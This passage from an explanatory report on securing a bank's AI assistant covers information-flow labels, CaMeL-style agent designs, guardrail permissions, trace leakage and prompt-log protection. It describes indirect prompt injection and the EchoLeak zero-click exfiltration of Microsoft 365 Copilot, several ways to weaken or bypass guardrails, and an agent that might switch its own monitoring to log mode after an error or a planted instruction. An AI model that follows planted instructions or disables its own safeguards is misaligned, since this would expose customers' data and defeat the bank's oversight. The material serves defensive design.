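The software therefore lets the summary go to Bilal. It blocks an email to both Bilal and Dev, because Dev isn't allowed to read the complaint. The software makes this comparison without the model, so a persuasive sentence in one of the documents can't change the result.

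This rule is deliberately cautious. Ana could safely read the summary if it contained nothing from the fraud note, but the software can't reliably tell which documents influenced the model, so it applies the restrictions of everything the model received. The list of permitted readers can shrink quickly as a result. If each of 1,000 employees has an independent 50% chance of being allowed to read any given document, on average only about one of them may read a summary of ten documents (1,000 / 2¹⁰). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses this problem, called label explosion, and recommends using labels in addition to least privilege. An assistant that opens fewer files also produces summaries with less restrictive labels.

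A user may legitimately want to send information to someone who is not on the list. For example, Clara may ask the assistant to email her statement to her accountant. The bank could allow this because the request came from her, but refuse it if it came from a letter the assistant had fetched. Attackers can plant instructions in such documents, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Agents therefore often use a separate label to mark data as trusted or untrusted, and treat anything derived from both kinds as untrusted. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a combined rule that lets data leave if every recipient may read it or if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

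Even with labels, an assistant's actions can hint at confidential information. Suppose the assistant opens the confidential fraud note and then books an urgent meeting with the branch manager. The invitation contains nothing from the note, but the manager may guess why it came. FIDES restricts direct copying of data but not this kind of inference. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing both would essentially stop an agent from taking any publicly visible action after opening anything secret.

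### CaMeL and the tasks it can no longer complete

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines labels with a strict division of work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. A planning model writes a short program based on the user's request and descriptions of the tools, without seeing any of the fetched text. A second model, which has no tools, processes the fetched text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the policies before each tool call.

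If Clara asks for a summary of the shop's letter to be emailed to her husband, the program fetches the letter, has the second model summarise it, and emails him the result. Instructions hidden in the letter could spoil the summary, but they can't add a step or change the recipient.

The design can make tasks harder to complete even without any policies, because the planning model must write the program before anyone knows what the documents contain. If the letter refers to an invoice that Clara also needs, the program may have no step for fetching it. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks with no policies in force. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

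Policies also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Two groups measured this effect on AgentDojo, a public collection of tasks for testing agents against planted instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compares CaMeL with the group's own agent, RANDORI, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each run three times with GPT-5.2. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) compares CaMeL with the group's own system, ELBA, on 21 workplace messaging tasks with four recent models. The table gives the number of tasks completed without an attack.

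| Test | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies | Newer system with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 48 runs | 32 | 18 | 36 (RANDORI) |
| Messaging, 21 tasks | 13–17 | 4–6 | 8–10 (ELBA) |

*SecureClaw* (2026) similarly reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks and that none of the 629 attacks against it succeeded. All three comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival system, and the results depend on which policies those researchers chose. In all three, though, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and left many ordinary tasks unfinished.

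RANDORI did better partly because its programs can mark selected untrusted text as trusted. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 36 banking runs with this option and 30 without it. The option can also let attacks through. Two of 1,296 attacks on RANDORI succeeded, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents.

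These figures probably overstate what the bank would lose if it only wanted to keep data from the wrong readers. Costa and colleagues added labels and policies to an ordinary GPT-4o agent. Its completion rate on banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and many of those tasks required it to follow instructions in an untrusted file. On travel tasks, the rate was 70% without policies and 73% with them. Many of the travel tools could act on untrusted text if every recipient was allowed to read the data, and no task broke that rule.

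### Planning around the labels

An agent may waste effort on forbidden actions if its planning model isn't given the policies. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, address this with PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES. Like FIDES, it hides untrusted text from the planning model. It also gives the model the labels and policies that apply, and requires it to justify opening any hidden text.

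When PRUDENTIA needs to open such text, it can ask the user to endorse the text as trustworthy. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can then approve the email once instead of approving each action. PRUDENTIA deliberately has no similar option for lifting confidentiality, because whether someone should share private information depends on the situation. The user has to approve each disclosure, which fits the theory of contextual integrity better than a general permission would.

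Kolluri and colleagues counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without asking a person for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1%, FIDES completed 50.1%, and an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%. By this measure, labels let an agent do more on its own, because software can approve harmless actions that would otherwise wait for a person.

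The gain is smaller if people are available to approve actions. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES 75.7%, but PRUDENTIA needed about 19 approvals across the test and FIDES about 37. With fewer requests, employees at a bank might also read each one more carefully.

All of these systems can lose track of a label. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes leaves a value marked as public even though it depends on a secret. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protection can fail when one agent passes fetched text to another as part of its instructions, because the receiving agent treats the text as trusted. They fix this by sending the instructions and the data separately. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys other attempts to extend labels, including one that carries them from parts of a web page to an agent's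 clicks and typing.

### Two failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats. In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract confidential data from it by sending the employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account. If Copilot fetched the email while answering a question, the model could follow instructions planted in the email and send out other text from the prompt. The employee did not have to click anything, and Microsoft's filter for planted instructions did not catch the email.

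Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Aim sells protection against such attacks, but a separate case study, Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, also describes the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) as exploitable through a single email.

Permission-aware retrieval would not have prevented EchoLeak, because Copilot fetched files that the employee was entitled to read. The failure was that the data then went to an outsider. Checking reader labels could have stopped this, since the outsider was not a permitted reader, but only if the check covered every way data could leave the application. In its basic form, FIDES checks policies just before tool calls and treats responses to the user as harmless, though Costa and colleagues note that developers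 can check responses too.

Organisations can label emails as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing them, but in early 2026 Copilot processed labelled emails despite such policies. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a service notice of 3 February in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft's acknowledgement that Copilot was summarising these emails despite the policy, and Underhill (2026) also reports the company's confirmation in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*.

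Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix, which it expected to complete by 24 February. Office365ITPros tested Copilot after the fix arrived, using a labelled email about an invented project. Copilot found the email but did not disclose its contents.

This was probably less serious than EchoLeak, because the affected folders were in the employee's own mailbox and the published accounts don't describe anyone reading a colleague's email. But organisations had decided that Copilot should not process these messages, and it did so for at least two weeks. Office365ITPros points out that sent email would have been easy to test before release. RAND recommends automated tests of permission rules. The bank could place a fictitious customer's file in every store that its assistant searches, then ask for that file from another customer's login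 after each software update.

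## Who may read and change guardrail rules

An employee who can't open Daniel's complaint could still expose it by adding an exception to the rule that hides it. The bank therefore needs to restrict who can change the guardrail's settings. It also needs to restrict who can read them, because some rules are themselves confidential.

### What a guardrail configuration contains

The table lists the usual parts of a configuration, with invented examples from the bank.

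| Part | Example | What a reader learns | What an editor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Personal data, credentials, investment advice | Which kinds of text nobody checks | Switch off a whole kind of check |
| Thresholds | Block at a score of 0.8 | How close to the limit a text may come | Let more through, or block nearly everything |
| Word list | "Project Heron", a planned merger | The secret itself | Remove the name, or add "refund" so that every complaint fails |
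| Patterns | The format of the bank's access keys | Which formats the guardrail misses | Narrow a pattern until it matches nothing |
| Exceptions | Test accounts skip the card check | A way around the rule | Add their own account |
| Policy text | What counts as a merger document | The bank's reasoning, and perhaps real cases | Redefine what is confidential |
| Refusal message | "Please call us about large transfers" | Little, since blocked customers read it anyway | Send blocked customers to a thief's phone number |

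The word list can be the most sensitive part of a guardrail. It must include the name "Project Heron" to stop employees from pasting that name into a chatbot, but an employee who has never heard of the merger could learn of it by opening the list. Notes attached to a rule can reveal just as much. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, a pattern can have up to 500 characters and its optional description up to 1,000, according to AWS's *GuardrailRegex*. An author who wrote "added for the Heron bid" in the description would disclose the bid to everyone who can read the rule.

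Policy text often contains examples. The Databricks guide *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* recommends them because they make a model's decisions more consistent than longer instructions do. If a policy's author copies examples from real merger emails, anyone who can open the policy can read the copied text, so invented examples are safer.

### A permission table for the bank

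Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role, such as policy author, so when an author moves to marketing, an administrator removes one role instead of dozens of separate permissions. Attribute-based access control allows finer restrictions, such as letting an author edit the mortgage assistant's guardrail rules only if she works in the mortgage department and has signed in from a bank computer.

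In the table below, "apply" means running the guardrail on live conversations and "test" means running it on sample text.

| Role | Apply | View | Test | Edit | Approve | Disable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Only through the assistant | No | No | No | No | No |
| Application service | Approved version only | No | No | No | No | No |
| Developer | No | Yes, except confidential lists | Yes, with an invented word list | No | No | No |
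| Policy author | No | Yes | Yes | Drafts only | No | No |
| Approver | No | Yes | Yes | No | Other people's changes | In an emergency, with an alert |
| Auditor | No | Yes, with the full history | No | No | No | No |

The application service, the program that handles Clara's chat, sends her message to the guardrail and needs only a decision in return. Because it accepts messages from the internet, it is probably one of the easier parts of the system to break into. An intruder could copy the whole word list with one request if the service can view the rules, but would have to guess names one at a time if the service can only apply them. A developer who could test against the real list could guess names in the same way, so the table gives developers an invented list.

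The author and the approver should be different people because an author who can approve her own work can quietly raise a transfer limit. She may also miss honest mistakes because she knows what she meant the rule to do. The approver can't edit rules, because if she could, a last-minute correction would go live after only one person had read it.

Roles alone can't enforce this separation. A small bank may give one employee both roles, and a check that looks only at roles would let her approve her own change. The bank needs a rule that also uses an attribute of the change:

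may approve = has the approver role AND did not write this change

### How Amazon, Microsoft and Databricks divide permissions

Bedrock's permissions are detailed enough to implement most of this table. AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists separate permissions to create, read, list, update and delete guardrails, and another to apply them. A program that filters text from a model outside Bedrock needs only the permission to apply guardrails.

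AWS's sample policies are much looser. The sample for managing guardrails combines reading, editing and deleting, and covers every guardrail. The bank would have to split it to give an auditor read access alone. The samples in AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* grant permission to both read and apply the configuration, in one case to a whole organisation. A reader in another account would still need permission from that account's administrators, but the team that owns the rules would no longer decide who can read them. Applying a shared guardrail doesn't require reading it, so the bank should be able to leave out the read permission.

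Configuring guardrails in Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, requires the Foundry Account Owner role or higher, according to Microsoft. Account owners manage projects and models but can't build in them, while developers usually hold the Foundry User role, which lets them build but not manage. This roughly separates developers from the people who set policy. However, account owners can give themselves the Foundry User role, and Microsoft warns that a program that signs in with an access key gets full access without role restrictions.

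In Foundry, Microsoft requires a senior role to edit guardrail policies but only project access to view them, so a policy is a poor place for a secret project name. According to Microsoft, customers can adjust the severity thresholds of its content filters themselves but need its approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. The approval requirement mainly covers filters for harmful content such as violence and hate, so it wouldn't stop a bank employee from weakening a rule about mergers.

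Databricks' guardrails, which are still in beta, use a second language model to judge each message. End users need permission to query the main model but not the judging model. If an employee set up the judging model's endpoint, the endpoint runs with its owner's permissions, and the guardrail fails if the owner loses access to the underlying model. A failed guardrail blocks the request, so the assistant could stop answering customers if the policy author leaves and the bank closes her account. The bank could avoid this by making a service account the endpoint's owner.

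| Product | What a calling program needs | What the caller can influence | What the caller can learn when a rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Permission to apply the guardrail | Which parts of the text the guardrail checks | Topic names, matched text, patterns and filter strengths |
| Microsoft Foundry | Foundry User role or an access key | Which stored guardrail applies | Category, severity and whether the filter acted |
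| Databricks | Permission to query the endpoint | What appears in earlier messages, which the guardrail doesn't check | The guardrail's name |

### Weakening a check without editing the rule

A developer who can't edit a rule may still be able to stop it from working. In Bedrock, the program calling the model can mark which parts of a conversation the guardrail should check. This is useful when earlier messages have already passed, but a developer could mark one harmless sentence and leave the rest unmarked. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* says that the guardrail skips everything unmarked, but then gives an example in which a word filter still checks unmarked text. The bank would have to test which is true for its own rules. By default, a guardrail attached to a model call also doesn't check what tools return, so the contents of Clara's account file would go to the model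 unchecked unless the application submitted them to the guardrail separately.

Administrators can close the first gap. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes how a central team can impose a guardrail on every account and ignore callers' markings. The text recommends ignoring the markings, but the sample policy beside it is set to honour them, so an administrator who copied the sample would leave the gap open. The central team also has to set up the guardrail separately in each region where AWS runs the service. An employee who could call a model in a region the team forgot would avoid the guardrail entirely.

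When the organisation, the account and the request each specify a guardrail, Bedrock applies all three, and the strictest setting takes precedence. A development team can therefore add to the central rules but can't remove them. Banks that don't use central enforcement can use an access policy to require a particular guardrail, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) describes.

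In Foundry, by contrast, a program can name a different stored guardrail in a request, and that guardrail replaces the one assigned to the model for that call. An agent's guardrail also overrides the model's. If an old, lax guardrail is still on the bank's account, a developer might be able to select it even without permission to edit anything. The bank should delete guardrails it no longer uses and have its gateway remove any guardrail choice from incoming requests.

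### Guards that receive their policy with each request

Some guards store no policy. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) presents an open-source guard that receives the list of forbidden categories and the threshold with each request, so one guard can serve very different applications without retraining or restarting. In the paper's examples, a financial company might focus on data leaks and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site might turn off the filter for political content.

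The guard is a language model whose first word of output is either "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing, the model gives each word a raw score, z, and the software converts the two scores into a probability:

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

The guard flags the text if this probability is at least the threshold τ. If a message scores 1.4 for "unsafe" and 1.0 for "safe", the probability is 4.06 / (2.72 + 4.06), or about 0.60. The guard therefore flags the message at τ = 0.5 but lets it through at τ = 0.7.

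Whoever writes the request can therefore turn the guard off by setting τ = 1. The probability is always below 1, so the guard then flags nothing, apart from rounding errors. Leaving a category out of the list turns the guard off for that category. The writer could also weaken the guard by accident. Wang and Li describe high sensitivity as acting on weaker signs of danger, which requires a low threshold, but their example settings give "high" a threshold of 0.7 and "low" a threshold of 0.3. Someone who chose "high" to be strict might get the most permissive setting.

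Amazon introduced something similar in June 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), a program can request individual checks at any step of an agent's work and use the numerical scores it receives to decide whether to block, pass, retry or log. This suits agents, because opening a web page and sending a payment carry different risks. But AWS's *Set up permissions* points out that there is no stored guardrail for an access policy to refer to. The bank can control which programs may request checks, but the application's code sets the checks and thresholds, so anyone who can change the code can change the safeguard.

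A gateway can restore the separation. The application sends the gateway its signed identity and the text to check. The gateway discards any policy that came with the request, looks up the approved policy for that application and sends it to the guard with the text. The application must have no other route to the guard or the model, or a developer could bypass the gateway. Databricks uses a similar design, in which its gateway adds the policy text from the stored rule to every call to the judging model. Wang and Li's platform can also run as a gateway. A gateway's administrators can change every application's policy, so they need the same approval process as policy authors.

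### What diagnostic traces return to the caller

A trace records which checks ran and what they found. Developers need traces to fix false alarms, but traces can reveal rules that those developers aren't allowed to read.

In Bedrock, a program that can only apply a guardrail may learn much of the guardrail's configuration from the results. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) says a result can contain the name of a forbidden topic, the strength setting of a content filter, the word that matched, and both the score and the threshold of a check on whether the response fits its sources. If a custom pattern matched, the result can also include the pattern itself, as AWS's *GuardrailRegexFilter* confirms. One message containing an access key could give the caller the exact pattern the bank uses to find such keys.

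By default, the results list only what the guardrail detected, but the caller can ask for the full output, which also lists topics and filters that were not triggered. One harmless message should therefore be enough to get the names of all forbidden topics. The full output doesn't list unmatched words or patterns, so the bank should put "Project Heron" in the word list and give any related topic a neutral name such as "Topic 14".

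Traces also contain the text that the guardrail was meant to hide. If Bedrock masks Clara's name in a response, the trace includes her name and the whole unmasked response. AWS warns developers to treat traces as sensitive and not to log them with ordinary responses. But developers have a good reason to turn tracing on, because without it Bedrock returns the same code for a masked response and a blocked one.

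Foundry returns less information, but a caller can still work out some settings. Each result gives the category, the severity (safe, low, medium or high) and whether the filter acted. If one message comes back as "low, not filtered" and another as "medium, filtered", the caller can tell that filtering starts at medium.

Databricks includes the name of the guardrail in the error message, so a guardrail called "Heron merger" would disclose the merger whenever it blocked something. If the bank turns on logging for the judging model, the log contains the full policy text with each message. An employee with access to that log could read the policy even without permission to view the rule.

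The bank's gateway could receive the full trace but send the application only the outcome (allowed, masked or blocked) and a random reference number. If Clara complains about a refusal, a support agent with permission to open that violation record can use the number to find it.

### Versions, staged release and emergency changes

Suppose the policy author wants to rewrite the card-number rule because it flags too many order numbers and misses card numbers with unusual spacing. In Bedrock, she would edit the draft and save it as a numbered version, say version 8, which nobody can change afterwards. The approver would read version 8, then change the central setting from version 7 to version 8. If the approver read the draft instead, the author could alter it after the review.

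The author therefore needs permission to edit drafts and create versions, while only the approver can change which version is in force. This separation works only if applications don't use the draft. AWS's tutorial has developers create a numbered version, but its sample code uses the draft. An application built from that code might pick up every edit without approval.

Before release, the bank should run both versions on the same labelled test prompts. Suppose the guardrail should stop 300 of these prompts, and version 7 stops 280 while version 8 stops 285. Version 8 stops five more overall, but it may stop 11 that version 7 missed and miss six that version 7 stopped. The approver needs to read those six before deciding.

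If version 8 stops all 280 prompts that version 7 stopped, it could still miss up to about 3/280, or 1.1%, of such prompts in use, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the test prompts resemble what customers and employees write.

The next stage is to run the new version on live messages without letting it act. Databricks' Log mode does this and records what the guardrail would have done. But in this mode, messages still go through if the guardrail fails or times out, so seeing no false alarms may mean the guardrail never ran. The bank should check that the number of recorded decisions matches the number of messages. It can then enforce the new version for a small share of customers before enforcing it for everyone.

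A stricter rule can also cause an outage. When a central team enforces a guardrail in Bedrock, any program without permission to apply it will have its calls fail. AWS strongly recommends testing this permission beforehand. In Foundry, a newly assigned guardrail takes effect immediately, so Microsoft advises testing it on a model that customers don't use.

Software can recognise many changes that weaken a rule, including a higher blocking threshold, a shorter word list, a new exception, a switch from enforcing to logging, and a return to an older version. Each should trigger an alert to someone who can't make these changes, such as the auditor. It is harder to tell from the wording whether an edit to policy text weakens a rule, so those edits should trigger an alert if any test prompt that the guardrail used to block now gets through.

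Some changes can't wait for the full process. If a faulty rule blocks every message containing the word "account", customers can't use the assistant until someone turns the rule off. According to the table, an approver may do this alone, but the change should expire after a few hours unless a second person confirms it. Returning to the last approved version is usually safer than disabling the whole guardrail, although it also removes any protection added since then. The bank may also need to tighten a rule quickly if attackers have found a gap. That change should have the same time limit, because hastily blocking a word can stop thousands of legitimate complaints.

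### AI agents with permission to change safeguards

Companies increasingly use agents to maintain software, and an agent that works under a developer's login can do whatever that developer can. If the developer can switch a guardrail to Log mode, the agent can too, and it might do so because of an error, a planted instruction or an overly broad reading of its task. An agent without write access can't change its monitoring, even if it misinterprets an instruction to leave the monitoring alone.

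An agent should have its own identity, with no permission to edit, approve or disable the guardrails that apply to it. The restriction also has to cover indirect routes. An agent that can assign roles could give itself the missing permission, and one that can edit the gateway's code or choose which guardrails apply to a request could bypass them without editing them.

Developers can easily grant too much access by following the documentation. AWS tells developers who use guardrails with an agent to attach the guardrail permissions to the service role for agents. The same page gives one sample policy for managing guardrails and another for applying them. A developer who attached both would allow that role to update or delete every guardrail in the account. Microsoft's advice for Foundry is safer. It recommends the Foundry User role for a project's own identity, and that role cannot configure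 guardrails. The Foundry Owner role can both build agents and manage the resources they run on, so the bank should not give it to an agent.

An agent can still help revise the rules. It could read a week of false alarms about order numbers, draft a narrower pattern and run the test prompts. It would then be acting as a policy author, so an employee would have to approve the new version.

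## Protecting prompt logs and violation records

A guardrail that blocks a message to protect a secret may copy that secret into a log that more people can read. Suppose the bank's guardrail blocks any message containing a full card number, and Clara pastes hers. The model never receives the number, but if the violation record includes her message, the fraud team, the developers and the support desk may be able to find the number there.

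The violation log is also more valuable to a thief than the ordinary chat log, because the guardrail has already flagged the prompts likely to contain secrets. In the earlier example of a million prompts, about two-thirds of the flagged prompts contained a secret, compared with only 2% of all prompts.

### A full record and a minimal one

The table shows two ways to record Clara's blocked message, with invented values.

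| Field | Full record | Minimal record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 March, 14:32:07 | 10 March, 14:32:07 |
| Rule | "Full card number in chat", with its pattern | R-114, version 8 |
| Severity | Score 0.97, threshold 0.80 | Medium |
| Person | Clara Reyes, account 20715583 | Keyed hash 7c1e… |
| Matched text | 4111 1111 1111 1111 | Keyed hash b92f… |
| Message | "I'm Clara Reyes. Northgate Shoes charged my card…" | Pointer to encrypted text T-88213 |

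A keyed hash is a code that nobody can calculate without a secret key. The same card number always gives the same code under the same key, so an investigator can still use the minimal record to find other records involving that number.

| Task | With the full record | With the minimal record |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often a rule fires | Yes | Yes |
| Find out whether 50 alerts involve one card | Yes | Yes, by comparing the codes |
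| Search for a card that a customer has reported stolen | Yes | Yes, if the key's holder calculates its code |
| Decide whether the alert was a mistake | Yes | Only after opening the encrypted text |
| Contact the customer | Yes | Only after matching the code to an account |

Most daily work consists of the first two tasks, such as noticing that version 8 of a rule fires four times as often as version 7. Analysts don't need to see card numbers to do this work.

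The minimal record isn't anonymous, though. If Clara was the only customer chatting at 14:32:07, anyone who can also open the login records can work out that the message was hers. Rounding the time to the nearest hour would help, but would make a ten-minute attack harder to reconstruct.

### Guessing a card number from its hash

A hash without a key does not hide the card number well enough, because a thief who knows that the hidden text is a card number can hash every possible card number until one matches.

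There are 10¹⁵ possible 16-digit numbers that pass the Luhn check, because the first 15 digits determine the last. A modern graphics card can calculate about ten billion hashes of a common type per second, so it could try them all in about 28 hours. The thief can usually narrow the search, because the first eight digits often identify the bank. That leaves seven unknown digits and a check digit, or ten million candidates, which the graphics card would try in a thousandth of a second.

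If the log also shows the last four digits, as many systems do to help support staff, only four digits are unknown. One in ten combinations passes the Luhn check, so the thief has 1,000 numbers to try. A deliberately slow hash function would hardly help, because at a tenth of a second per guess, the thief could try them all in less than two minutes.

Some developers add random characters, called a salt, to each value before hashing it. This stops a thief from using a table of hashes prepared in advance. But the log normally stores the salt beside the hash, so anyone who steals the log can still test guesses at the original values. Using a different salt for each record would also stop investigators from matching two alerts about the same card.

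A keyed hash mixes a long secret key k into the calculation:

code = HMAC(k, card number)

HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with a hash function. A thief who has the log but not k can't test guesses. The bank therefore has to keep k in a separate service that calculates codes on request. An employee who can send that service unlimited requests could still try all ten million numbers, so the service should limit and record each person's requests.

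The bank also has to decide how often to change the key. If it uses a new key every three months, investigators can match alerts within a quarter but not across quarters. But once the bank destroys an old key, nobody can test guesses against the records made with it.

### Keeping the text away from the record

The bank should remove the card number before writing the record to disk. If the application saves the original message and a nightly program cleans it, backups and monitoring tools may have copied the number by then. The bank should also remove the number from error reports before saving them, because they often include whatever the program was processing when it failed.

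Redaction only removes what the detector finds. In the example of a million prompts, the detector missed 700 secrets. If the bank redacted every prompt with the same detector before logging it, all 700 would be in the log in plain text. It is safer not to log the text of ordinary conversations unless someone has a specific need for it.

The bank can store the text of flagged messages separately from the records. The software encrypts each message with a unique key, then encrypts that key with a master key held in another service. Log administrators can copy, move and back up the files without being able to read them. Deleting a message's key makes every copy of that message unreadable, including copies in old backups that would be hard to find and erase.

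An investigator who needs the text would enter a reason, such as a complaint number, and a colleague from another team would approve access to that one record for perhaps an hour. Microsoft describes a similar arrangement for staff who investigate possible abuse of the models it hosts. Reviewers use secured workstations, look up prompts by request number, and need temporary approval from a team manager. Approval can become a formality if two colleagues routinely approve each other's requests, so an auditor should check a sample of the reasons against the actual cases.

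The system should also record each viewing, in a log that the viewers can't change. One method is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The bank can store the latest hash with an outside auditor each night, so that if an employee rewrites the whole chain, the new hash won't match the auditor's copy. The viewing log should contain the record's number but not its text, because otherwise it would also hold confidential information and the bank would need another log to record who viewed it.

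Retention limits reduce how much a thief can take. A store that keeps flagged text for 30 days holds about a twelfth of what it would hold if it kept the text for a year. The bank could keep the minimal records longer, because it needs several months of counts to notice trends. But this can be unfair to the people the records describe if nobody can check whether a flag was right once the text is deleted.

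### Original text in product logs

Amazon Bedrock can mask a card number in a prompt and still log the original. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, masking applies only to what the model receives and returns. If the bank has turned on logging of model calls, the log's input field always contains the unmodified request, regardless of what the guardrail did. A bank that tests only the assistant's answers could miss the unmasked data in its logs. AWS tells customers to mask the logs with a separate feature of its logging service.

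Bedrock's filter also skips the values the model passes to tools. If the model sends Clara's email address to a program that writes a file, the program receives the address unmasked and may record it in its own log.

Cloudflare offers customers more protection in a product that monitors employees' use of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. As Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) explains, the product logs prompts and responses but encrypts them with a public key that the customer supplies. Only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt them, so Cloudflare can't read the stored text, although it does process the text in readable form while checking it. The log also gives each conversation a number, which lets the holder of the private key reconstruct the whole exchange, so the bank should guard that key as carefully as the chats.

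Cloudflare also keeps numerical summaries of a small, anonymised share of past prompts so that, if a model fails, it can classify a new prompt by its similarity to old ones. A bank that promises to delete a customer's text needs to ask about derived data like this too.

By contrast, when the gateway that Cloudflare sells for companies' own AI applications flags a response without blocking it, the customer receives the original, and the gateway logs its findings. Cloudflare's documentation doesn't specify whether the logged text is the original. The bank can find out by sending an invented card number that passes the Luhn check and then searching the logs for it. Visa's test number might not work because some detectors are designed to ignore it.

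### Flagged text at the model provider

The model provider also keeps records. It uses classifiers to detect customers who use the model for fraud, hacking or other abuse, and a false alarm can lead the provider's staff to read an innocent customer's text. The table compares the terms for business customers in OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Microsoft's documentation and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

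| Provider | How long it may keep flagged text | Who may read it | What customers can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires | Staff, in some cases | Prompts and responses, with OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 years | A small group of approved reviewers | Prompts and responses, but by default not for its most capable models |
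| Microsoft | No period stated | Authorised employees with temporary approval | Storage and human review, but not automated review |
| Google | Up to 90 days for most of its own models | Authorised employees | Logging for most of its own models, under a Master Agreement |

Microsoft's unstated retention period is probably 30 days. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, gave that figure in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, but this was a forum answer to a customer in February 2025, not a contractual term. If Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring, customers can easily verify it in their account, where a setting called ContentLogging appears with the value "false".

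Contracts that exclude such storage are often called "zero data retention", but providers still keep some data under them. OpenAI's exclusion covers only certain functions, so files that a developer uploads remain until someone deletes them. OpenAI also retains images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and may keep encrypted data derived from a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists settings that the customer has to change, and three features whose storage nobody can turn off. If the assistant uses Google Search to support its answers, Google keeps the queries for up to three days, and if it uses Google Maps, Google keeps the prompts and output for 30 days. Google also keeps prompts and search results from its research agent, Deep Research, for seven days unless the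 customer deletes the session sooner.

OpenAI can also end the exclusion for a particular customer and model, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. The bank should decide in advance what its assistant would do if such a notice arrived.

Retention terms have become stricter for the most capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse only becomes visible across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden question. Anthropic's staff can't read these conversations by default. Reviewers get access only through a controlled route, for example after an automated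 flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Google keeps logs of every prompt and response for up to 30 days when customers use designated Anthropic or OpenAI models through its cloud.

When a customer buys a model through another company's cloud, it can also be unclear who holds the text. Anthropic says that data retained from customers who use these models through Google stays in Google's cloud, but Google requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both statements could be true if Anthropic examines the data where Google stores it, but a bank would want written confirmation of that arrangement.

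### Monitoring without giving the provider the text

Many banks and hospitals found these terms hard to accept, and both OpenAI and Anthropic responded with systems that keep the monitored text under the customer's control. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The text can stay on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of a suspected problem, and the customer decides whether to share more to appeal.

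Under the safeguards described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the data in their cloud account under their own keys, and flags go directly to their reviewers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a phased introduction from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Anthropic's Fable models with zero retention for internal applications.

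These systems would keep Clara's messages away from the provider's staff. But a bank that previously stored no prompts would now have to protect a rolling archive of them and a list of the suspicious ones. An employee may also be worse off if a classifier wrongly flags her prompts as an attempted attack, because the investigators would work for her employer, and they could discipline her.

### DeepSeek's open database

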